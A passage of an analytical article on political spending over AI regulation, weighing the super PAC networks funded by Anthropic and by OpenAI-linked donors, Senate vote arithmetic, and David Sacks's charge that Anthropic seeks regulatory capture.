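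The money could also work by frightening politicians it never targeted. Molly White, a researcher who criticises the technology industry, told WKAR that super PACs use their victories to threaten other candidates. If a senator quietly dropped an audit requirement to avoid $8 million of hostile advertising, the effect would not show up in election results. Public opinion puts pressure on politicians in the opposite direction. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and one former White House adviser expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the donors.

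Opponents of regulation also need fewer victories. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Democrats will have 56 seats, and the president can veto a bill that passes. The spokesman's network can succeed by keeping a few senators undecided, whereas Public First has to help build a majority large enough to pass a law.

### The charge against Anthropic

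In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it was spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei replied publicly that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported SB 53 partly because it spared smaller firms.

The reply is convincing but incomplete. SB 53's revenue threshold puts the main duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals and exempts nearly every new competitor from them, but regulation could still help Anthropic against rivals of its own size. A company that already publishes a safety framework and risk reports has less to change when the law requires them, and strict rules may make cautious customers think better of a supplier that asked for them. Sacks also had interests, as a technology investor and as a member of an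 administration that wanted fewer state laws.

Carpenter's test for capture requires policy to move away from the public interest and toward the industry. Anthropic's donations have not met it so far, because Public First has not secured any federal law. A fairer test will come if Congress considers rules that would burden Anthropic more than its competitors, such as a delay for the most capable model on the market.

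White thinks the battle between the two networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. If she is right, the need for growth helps explain why both sides spent so much. But that need alone cannot explain why they wanted different laws, since both companies have enormous computing bills, depend on outside investors and were preparing to sell shares.

The comparison is imperfect, however. Anthropic gave company money, while the money on the other side came from OpenAI's president and from investors. Andreessen and Horowitz also own stakes in many young companies, which could be hurt by state rules that would barely affect a large developer. OpenAI has asked governments for federal testing and a single national law, and these requests are closer to Anthropic's than Brockman's donations suggest. Public First Action, the non-profit that Anthropic funds, objects to freezing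 state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", so it too might accept preemption if the federal law were strong enough.
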